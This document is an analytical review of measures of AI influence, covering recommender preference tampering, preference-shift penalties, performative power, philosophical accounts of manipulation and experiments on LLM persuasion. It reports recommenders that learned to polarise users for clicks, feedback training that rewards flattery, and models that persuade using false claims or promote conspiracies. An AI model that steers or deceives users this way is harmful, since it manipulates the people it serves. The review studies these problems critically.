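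In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user begins with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. Showing partisan users an article from the opposing side raises their chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

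A hand calculation shows how tampering can increase clicks. If the system shows this user 30 left-wing articles, it can expect 12 clicks. Suppose that each right-wing article multiplies the chance of a left-wing click by 1.1. Seven right-wing articles then raise that chance to its limit of 0.75. The system can expect 0.7 clicks from those seven articles and 17.25 from the remaining 23 recommendations, for a total of about 18.

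The system trained with Q-learning on five users: two left-wing, two right-wing and one centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user. With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of an episode identifying what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it mostly showed left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The system could not shift the centrist's preferences in this way, and it recommended what the centrist already liked. The same three phases appeared with users who were not included in training.

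A much cruder recommender, which chose sources at random for ten steps and then kept to whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training runs converged on tampering even though other good policies existed. But the result also suggests that a designer could rule out tampering without losing many clicks, at least in this environment.

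In the second definition, the undisturbed person is someone whose preferences do not respond to recommendations. Experimenters can easily simulate such a person by switching the effect off. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead infer exploitation from the pattern of recommendations, with the centrist as an informal check. With real users, nobody can switch the effect off to train a second system for comparison.

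The definition is also too broad. Suppose clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users lose trust in the service, and a system avoids it for this reason. The same system would show clickbait if recommendations did not affect users' opinions. Because its recommendations differ between the two cases, it counts as exploiting user tampering under the definition, even though it has only avoided losing users' trust.

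### Induced preference shift

A company that is choosing between recommenders would like to know how each would change its users before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate this from records of what an existing service showed people and what they chose:

1. The designer assumes a *choice model*, which gives the probability that a user with given preferences chooses each item on offer.
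2. A neural network learns to estimate each user's next preferences from their history, so that the choice model then predicts their actual choices well.
3. The designer simulates the new recommender. The network predicts a user's choice, the simulation adds it to the history as if it had happened, and the process repeats.

The result is a predicted path of preferences, and the designer compares it with a reference path that seems safe. If uₜ stands for the user's preferences at step t, and xₜ · uₜ for the value that someone with those preferences gets from the chosen item, the gap is

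D = Σ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(reference) ]

where the sum runs over time. For example, suppose a user who used to get a value of 1 from a political video now gets 3, and watches ten of them. Judged by current preferences the videos are worth 30, judged by the initial ones they are worth 10, and D is 20.

Carroll and colleagues use two reference paths. One assumes that users keep their initial preferences. The other is how their preferences would develop if the service recommended items at random, which Carroll and colleagues call "natural" shift. They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. These users gradually adapt their tastes to what they expect to be offered. The table compares recommenders that maximise immediate engagement (myopic) with ones that maximise it over the long term. The penalised versions give equal weight to all three columns:

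| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender produced the highest engagement, but the items chosen under it had no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. Penalising it reduced engagement by about 30 per cent and kept users much closer to both reference paths.

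These results assume full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders inside the learned model instead, its estimates still ranked the penalised recommender above the ordinary one. The estimated sum of the three values was close to the true sum for the penalised recommender (15.15 versus 15.52) but far too high for the ordinary one (7.17 versus 3.36). A company that relied on these estimates would have chosen the correct recommender here but underestimated how badly the other one treated people.

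D can also be negative, so it is not a true distance. For the penalised long-term recommender, D measured against initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. A recommender that changed nobody's preferences would have a D of 0, so by this measure a system that makes people like its content less does better than one that has no effect.

The method infers preferences from observed choices, so it depends on the choice model. In the simulation, its estimates remained fairly accurate when that model was somewhat wrong. It forecasts how much the system will influence people's preferences, but it doesn't measure how much the system could change them.

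The weakest part is the baseline, which is meant to represent a person whose preferences the recommender has not disturbed. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare with users who had access to all content and could process it, but no such users exist, so they use random recommendations as a stand-in. Random recommendations also influence preferences. The simulated users adapted to them, drifting in the opposite direction from where the trained recommenders pushed them. Carroll and colleagues expect the penalty to discourage some harmless changes.

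### Whose preferences should count

A designer who knew exactly how people change would still have to decide which of a person's successive preferences the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives in a model where an AI system's actions can change a person's reward function. Two of these objectives conflict in their example of Bob, whom the system can turn into a conspiracy theorist.

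Bob values being shown conspiracy material at −100 with his natural outlook and at +100 once influenced. Suppose he values being left alone at 0 in either case, and the system acts three times.

*Real-time reward* scores each step by Bob's outlook at that step. Showing him the material every time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than the 0 for leaving him alone. *Initial reward* scores every step by the outlook Bob started with. Showing him the material every time then gives −300, so leaving him alone is best, even though the facts about Bob are the same.

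Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to optimising real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's outlook at the moment of clicking. They also prove that the problem grows with the planning horizon. Suppose a person has two possible outlooks and a change from one to the other is permanent. If the system would get a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, real-time reward favours making the change once the horizon is long enough. This is because the person's dislike of the change itself lowers reward only for a while, and the gain continues.

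Initial reward also has faults, although it looks safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one and bring him back whenever he starts to recover. Initial reward can also lead a system to change someone's preferences, as in a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then values each step at −10.

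The other objectives settle the matter in different ways:

| Objective | How it judges the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | By the person's outlook at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves the person satisfied |
| Natural shifts | By the outlooks the person would have had without the system | Cannot favour improvements on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the person's outlook at each step, but the system may not alter how it develops | Often permits only inaction |
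| Myopic reward | By the current step alone | Still favours quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one outlook that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every outlook the person could come to have must rate the system at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive. The three steps would score 300 by Bob's outlook at the end, and even a single step would be worth taking.

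This analysis measures whether an objective creates an incentive for influence. Carroll and colleagues say it does if every best policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. This baseline of inaction is fairly easy to imagine for a chatbot that nobody has to open, but much less clear for a news feed that has to show something. Carroll and colleagues advise more caution where inaction is hard to define. They also assume that the designer fully knows how the person's preferences change, which in practice the designer would have to learn.

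### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, approach the subject from competition policy. Regulators find it hard to say what market a video platform is in, and so hard to say whether it dominates that market. Hardt and colleagues propose measuring how much a firm can change the people who use its service:

P = max over f of [ average over people u of E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ] ]

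Here f is an action the firm could take, such as introducing a new ranking algorithm. The data that describe person u are z(u) as things stand and z_f(u) if the firm takes action f, and dist is a measure of the distance between them. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because there may be no single most disruptive action.)

POWER and performative power both combine a maximum with an average, but in opposite orders. POWER takes the value of the agent's best policy for each goal it might have, then averages over goals. Performative power averages the change across people for each action, then takes the largest of these averages. Its definition doesn't include the firm's goals, so a change in people counts whether or not the firm benefits.

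Applied by hand to the running example, with a distance of 1 for any change and one person in the population, the two measures give:

| Situation | POWER, outcome-only goals | P, if z records the outcome | P, if z records the desire or attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person, no way to convert them | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Obedient person, whom the agent now asks for Y | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent person, agent can still convert them | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
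| Person already converted for good | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectator, agent can change only the attitude | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Performative power registers influence over the spectator as long as the modeller includes the attitude in z. It gives 0 to an agent that can do nothing, so it doesn't mix control with luck, which was Oberman's criticism of POWER. It doesn't rise when the modeller divides an attitude into more grades between the same two extremes, but it does depend on the units.

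Performative power measures a firm's capacity to change people from how they are under its current behaviour. This baseline is a serious limitation. If a platform has already radicalised its users and can't change them further, its performative power over their politics is 0, because the formula's starting point is their already radicalised state.

P also doesn't show how influence is distributed among users, because it is an average. An action that transforms one user in a hundred and leaves the rest alone gives the same P as one that moves everybody by a hundredth as much. The distance has no direction, so leading people out of a conspiracy theory counts as much as leading them into it.

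#### Learning and steering

Although the formula leaves out the firm's goal, performative power limits how much the firm can gain from influence. Hardt and colleagues consider a firm that wants to make accurate predictions. It can *learn*, by fitting a model to people as its records show them, or it can *steer*, by choosing a model partly for its effect on people. They prove that

loss from learning ≤ loss from steering + 4LP

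where L is the most that the firm's loss can change per unit of change in people's data. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, steering can improve the firm's loss by at most 0.04. A small P therefore means a weak incentive to steer. A large P doesn't mean a strong one, because the firm may have no use for the changes it could cause.

Personalisation increases performative power. Suppose a platform has two users, and one possible ranking would change only the first user while another would change only the second. P is 1/2 if both users must get the same ranking, and 1 if the platform can give each user a different one.

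Competition reduces performative power. In one model, people change their behaviour to win a favourable decision from a firm, such as a better ranking for their videos, and they make more effort when the firm's service is better than the alternatives. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's performative power can fall to zero.

That result concerns each firm separately. Suppose a monopolist has a P of 1, and 100 firms then divide its users equally. Each firm can change only one user in a hundred, so each has a P of 0.01. If all 100 act alike, they together change every user, as the monopolist could. Turner's scenario of thousands of narrow systems that compete for people's attention has this structure, and scoring the systems one at a time would miss the danger with either performative power or POWER.

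#### Estimating it from outside

Because P is a maximum over actions, any action whose effect an investigator can estimate gives a lower bound on P, even if the investigator doesn't know the firm's algorithm or goals. Hardt and colleagues suggest using the order in which platforms display items. If swapping the top two items would lower the share of viewers who choose the original top item by 10 percentage points, P over viewing is at least 0.1, assuming that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another chooses.

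A display experiment measures what viewers consume, which can change even if their preferences don't. Viewers may pick the top item because they notice it first. To measure influence over preferences, the investigator would have to include preferences in z and find a way to observe them.

Like Kanwal and Tran's comparison of averages, a randomised experiment can miss influence that moves people in opposite directions. If a new ranking moves half the users to the left and half equally far to the right, the average stays the same. P counts these changes because it measures each person's change before averaging. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the new ranking, so the experiment gives only a lower bound on P.

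### Language models

The same distinctions apply to chatbots, which can respond to what a particular user says. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper treats the standard method of training language models on human feedback as close to final reward. People compare answers after reading them, so an answer that has persuaded them gets a better rating. Carroll and colleagues note that this can reward a model for flattery, for sounding authoritative or for hiding information, and that the flattery researchers have observed in language models is consistent with this effect.

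Training a personal chatbot on the preferences a user had at the start would be closer to initial reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) examines the case where the feedback comes from the users themselves. It also points to an obstacle to studying incentives from outside. In one widely reported case involving a chatbot platform, the company does not appear to have disclosed whether it optimises for user feedback. Without knowing this, an outsider can't draw the causal diagram or say which of the eight objectives the system comes closest to. Performative power avoids this problem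 because it does not refer to the firm's objective.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, studying patterns of disempowerment in real-world use of these systems. Real conversations remove the need for simulated users, who change their minds only in the ways the experimenters assume. However, a transcript can't show what the same user would have come to want without the chatbot. If someone asks about leaving a job and ends the conversation determined to resign, the chatbot may have talked them into it, or they may have already decided and wanted help with the letter.

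To separate these, a researcher could record what users want before they start using the chatbot, then randomly delay access for some of them. The delayed group would show how preferences develop, on average, without the chatbot. The experiment would measure exercised influence, and it would need to run for as long as that influence takes to build up, which was a year for Oberman's driver.

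## Why measures of outcomes cannot tell persuasion from manipulation

An experiment with delayed access could show that a chatbot made six in ten of its users want something they would not otherwise have wanted, but it would not show how. The chatbot might have given those users good reasons or frightened them.

### Equal transitions, equal scores

A measure is *state-based* if it depends only on the transitions between states, plus rewards and whatever else the modeller fixes in advance, such as a sensor or a baseline. POWER, attainable utility, empowerment and the measures of preference shift all fit this description. The argument against using them to detect manipulation is short:

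1. A state-based measure gives the same score to any two agents that produce the same transitions, if the modeller's other choices stay the same.
2. A good argument and a manipulative appeal can produce the same transitions in what a person believes, wants and does.
3. So a state-based measure can give persuasion and manipulation the same score.

In an invented example, with figures worked out by hand, a doctor and a salesman each talk to patients who do not want a home blood-pressure monitor. The doctor explains how readings taken at home would change the treatment. The salesman describes a man of the patient's age who collapsed in front of his children. Each gets 60 per cent of the patients to want a monitor, and everyone who comes to want one buys one. Both the doctor and the salesman have a POWER of 0.6, with uniform rewards for buying and not buying, and an empowerment of 0.41 bits.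 Dahl's M is also 0.6 for both, as is performative power if a changed desire counts as a distance of 1.

Adding detail to the state does not by itself let POWER distinguish persuasion from manipulation. It could be objected that the second premise holds only because the state is too coarse, since a fuller state would record that the doctor's patient remembers an explanation and the salesman's customer remembers a fright. But as with a spectator's approval and disapproval, POWER either is unaffected by the new variable or treats "informed" and "frightened" as interchangeable labels. The modeller has to decide which route counts as manipulation before the measure can reflect it.

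### Adding the truth to the state

Evidence supports a claim only if it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. A better fix is therefore to include in the model's state whether the claim is true, and check whether a speaker's success depends on it.

Suppose half the people in the example would benefit from a monitor. The doctor takes a reading first and shows it to the patient, while the salesman tells everyone the same story:

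| Speaker | Success with people who would benefit | Success with people who would not | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60 points |
| Salesman | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The averages are still equal, but only the doctor is more likely to succeed when the claim of benefit is true. Of the people the doctor wins over, 75 per cent would benefit, compared with 50 per cent of the salesman's customers, the same share as if he had picked them at random.

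The transitions now differ, but average POWER still does not distinguish the speakers. The doctor's POWER is 0.65 with a person who would benefit and 0.55 with one who would not, which averages to 0.6, and the salesman's is 0.6 with both. A quack who persuaded 30 per cent of those who would benefit and 90 per cent of the rest would also average 0.6. To separate the three, the modeller has to use the last column, the difference between the two persuasion rates, which is 60 points for the doctor, 0 for the salesman and −60 for the quack. Someone also has to establish, without relying on the speaker, who would benefit. A clinic could find out, but most political questions have no agreed answer.

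### What truth-tracking misses

Speakers can mislead by choosing which truths to tell. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of them real. The warning depends on whether those crashes happened, since a speaker who tells only truths could not have cited them otherwise, but not on whether your flight is dangerous. The modeller must therefore add the relevant fact to the state, in this case whether the flight is dangerous, and a speaker who selects facts well will often have made a different fact look relevant.

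Someone who pressures people can also steer them accurately. Suppose a nurse takes the same readings as the doctor but shames patients with high blood pressure into buying a monitor, and has the same success rates as the doctor, 90 and 30 per cent. The nurse and the doctor then get the same score for truth-tracking. A milder version of the problem arises in surgery, where patients may be more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. A surgeon who gives the survival figure only when the operation is the best choice says nothing false and steers people correctly, but philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation.

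Desires are even harder to check than beliefs, because there may be no fact that makes a desire correct. When a traveller comes to want the lake instead of the seaside, no timetable or blood test shows which desire is correct. Some philosophers think that desires can be objectively mistaken, but a measure that relied on this view would need a way to identify the mistaken ones. Asking whether the traveller will enjoy the lake only tests a belief about enjoyment, and people want many things for other reasons.

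*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) suggests looking at what people think about a change in their preferences. It distinguishes *meta-preferences*, which concern what one's preferences should be, from *preference-change preferences*, which concern how one comes to have them. Someone may be glad to have learned to like opera and still object to having acquired the taste through subliminal messages. A measure would then have to record each person's view of the process as well as its result. The same influence could be acceptable to one person and manipulative to another.

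### Accounts that look at the process

Philosophers have mostly tried to define manipulation by how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend an influential version of the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people do not notice and could not easily notice. This definition covers subliminal advertising but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss and which most people call manipulative. It might even exclude the salesman's influence, since his customers know that he is trying to sell them something. A defender can answer that his intentions, or the way the story affects his customers, may still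 be hidden.

According to Franklin and colleagues, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead considers an influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. That seems to describe the salesman better. However, graphic pictures of the effects of smoking also work largely through emotion and may give smokers no new information, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that these are clearly manipulative.

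On Robert Noggle's trickery account, manipulators try to make someone violate what the manipulators themselves regard as the norms for belief, desire or emotion. The salesman tricks his customers if he tries to make them more afraid than he thinks the risk warrants, but not if he is as frightened as they are. The philosopher Michael Klenk grants in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that this account explains many standard cases, and he thinks it avoids counterexamples that defeat the hidden-influence account, but he rejects it too. He proposes instead that manipulators are careless, in that they pick whatever method will have the desired effect without caring whether it shows people good reasons.

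The trickery and carelessness accounts of manipulation both concern the influencer's state of mind, which makes them awkward to apply to software. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds the trickery account useful when a person uses an AI system as a tool, as in fraud. The account works less well when the system itself manipulates people and nobody intended it to. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* addresses the related problem of deception with a formal definition, based on causal models of games, that applies to machine-learning systems. But using that definition still requires judging what the system intends and believes.

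#### Four properties of an AI system

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems through four properties, and each has its own problems of measurement:

- *Incentive*: changing people would improve the system's score in training. A causal diagram can reveal this, but a system may fail to act on an incentive, and a randomly initialised one could in principle manipulate people without any.
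- *Intent*: the system acts as if it were planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. An experimenter could change the circumstances and see whether the system finds another way to influence people. Researchers do not agree on a standard test.
- *Covertness*: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them is the obvious test, but the question itself may prompt them to say yes.
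- *Harm*: people end up worse off than they would have been otherwise. This requires a baseline and a judgement about which changes are bad.

Carroll and colleagues don't combine these into one definition. A definition that left out harm would count any deliberate influence as manipulation, even a program's choice of maths exercises to help pupils learn more. The researchers think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

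#### What the person would endorse

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, requires neither covertness nor intent for manipulation. He points out that advertisements can manipulate people who know exactly what the advertiser is doing, and that a dangerous system is a threat whatever goes on inside it. On his definition, a statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from the one they would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*, in which they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity and have had enough time to think. They need not reason well, because Tarsney does not want developers or regulators to decide what counts as rational. He defines deception in the same way, with beliefs in place of choices.

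His test needs three measurements of each person: what they would choose without the statement, what they choose after it, and what they would endorse under conditions as close to semi-ideal as the experimenter can arrange. The test measures outcomes, but the argument above doesn't apply to it because its standard comes from a third situation that the speaker did not bring about. If the salesman's customers would have decided against a monitor after a week reading the medical literature, he manipulated them.

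Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model with this test would take thousands of hours of human work, and he suggests training other AI systems to do some of it. Under the test, the nurse also did not manipulate the patients, as long as they would have endorsed buying a monitor. Tarsney accepts such results because he cares about where people end up, not whether they got there by deliberation. Franklin and colleagues would object that the way a preference forms matters in itself.

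Pure changes of desire cause a further difficulty. Suppose an advertiser puts Janet off mangoes by showing them next to pictures of maggots. Given unlimited information and time, Janet would have endorsed buying a mango before she saw the pictures, but might not afterwards. The result then depends on whether the experimenter puts the earlier or the later Janet in semi-ideal conditions. The Hoede-Bakker index has the same problem with the timing of inclinations.

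The accounts therefore require a measure to record different things:

| Account | What a measure would have to record |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Whether the person noticed the influence or could easily have done so |
| Reflective choice (Sunstein) | How far the influence worked through the person's own deliberation |
| Trickery (Noggle) | What the influencer thinks the person ought to believe, want or feel, and whether it aimed at something else |
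| Carelessness (Klenk) | Whether the influencer chose the method with any regard to the reasons it would show |
| Four properties (Carroll and colleagues) | The system's training incentives, signs of planning, people's awareness, and a baseline for harm |
| Semi-ideal conditions (Tarsney) | The person's choice before, after, and with full information and time |

None of these is a transition between the states in the running example.

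### A sender with nothing to hide

The prosecutor from the theory of Bayesian persuasion is a hard case for most of these accounts. His success depends partly on the truth, since his test leads the judge to convict all 30 guilty defendants but only 30 of the 70 innocent ones. She knows how the test works, so nothing about it is hidden. She reasons correctly, and he isn't trying to make her believe anything the evidence doesn't support. Only the carelessness account gives much basis for objecting to him, because he chose the test for the convictions it would produce, without caring how well it informed her.

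Suppose that the semi-ideal conditions in Tarsney's definition would reveal who is guilty. Without the test, the judge would have acquitted everyone. The incriminating result moves her towards the verdict she would endorse in those conditions in 30 cases and away from it in the other 30, so it tends to do neither. If the test result is instead the only information anyone could obtain, she is already in semi-ideal conditions once she has had time to think, and the prosecutor cannot have moved her away from the verdict she would endorse in them.

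It seems more accurate to say that the prosecutor steered the judge without manipulating her, and that the innocent defendants are the ones with grounds for complaint. But the tie depends on the judge knowing how he designed the test. If she wrongly thought that it incriminated only the guilty, she would still convict the same 60 people, but she would be certain of their guilt and would lose that certainty if she learned how the test worked.

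### What persuasion experiments record

Recent experiments have produced real pairs of speakers who had about the same effect by different methods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The models used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

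A successful appeal to facts need not contain true ones. The team had software check 466,769 claims, with professional fact-checkers reviewing a sample. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time with the facts prompt and 78 per cent with the others. The experimenters also varied the models themselves:

| Change | Share of claims that were accurate | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
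| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | Up 4.9 points | No detectable change |
| Telling a model to make up information | Down 2.5 points | No detectable change |
| Picking the replies that a second model predicted would persuade best | Down 2.2 points | Up 2.3 points |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | Down 12.5 points | Up 3.5 points |

The top two rows resemble the case of the doctor and the salesman. The models became more honest in one row and less honest in the other, and someone who saw only the shift in opinion could not have told which was which. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that lying is not what made the models in the bottom two rows persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of producing so many claims.

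*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner pair of cases. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. About 91 per cent of the theories were false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative, so asking them about the process would have favoured the side that was usually wrong.

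Despite the similar averages, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against a theory, but in only 7 per cent of those who heard the case for one. When the experimenters told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the decrease stayed at 11.0. Restricting the means speakers use can therefore distinguish speakers whose effects otherwise look alike. The restriction did not remove the problem of selective truths, however. Only 5.9 per cent of the model's claims for the theories were plainly false, yet it still made people somewhat more inclined to believe the theories.

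#### Against human experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, without telling listeners which they were talking to. Elite debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition, shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat. They had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000, but AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more. When the experimenters limited the AI to human speed and message length, it lost its advantage and was level with debaters who had trained against it. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

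The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much each kind of persuader shifted opinion than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These correlations don't prove that a false claim persuades as well as a true one, but they give no reason to expect an audience to notice false claims.

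The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on information, and the number of checkable claims the persuaders made helped predict which of them shifted opinion most.

How long a change of opinion lasts is also an outcome, and it cannot show whether the change came from persuasion or manipulation. A well-made deception can outlast a good argument that people forget. Psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner. The AI systems' long, rapid messages may have left less room for scrutiny, yet their effect lasted at least as well as the humans' did. After five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4.

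#### Attitudes and actions

In the same research, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, but donors also rated it above the fundraisers for stirring emotion and for building up their commitment step by step. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such ratings measure how people perceived the AI, not which strategies it used, and may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about which method worked on the donors.

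It also matters whether an experiment measures changes in attitudes or in actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were correlated. A measure based on stated opinions could therefore rank persuaders quite differently from one based on actions, even before we consider their methods.

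Researchers who study manipulation often supply the information that outcome measures lack. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards a hidden objective, and uses changes in belief to test an interface that warns users about it. This is reasonable in an experiment where the researchers built the manipulative system and know its objective. The same change in belief in the records of an ordinary chatbot would not show that the chatbot had a hidden objective.

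Costello and colleagues came closer to the comparison Tarsney wants, although they were not testing his definition. After a model argued for a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and participants' belief fell to about 6 points below where it started. If that corrected belief stands in for what people would endorse with better information, the first conversation moved them from 6 points away from it to 19. The substitute is crude because the correction also came from an AI system arguing one side. Participants who heard the case against a theory gave no such final rating, so the experiment cannot show whether that conversation left them closer to an informed view or took them past it.
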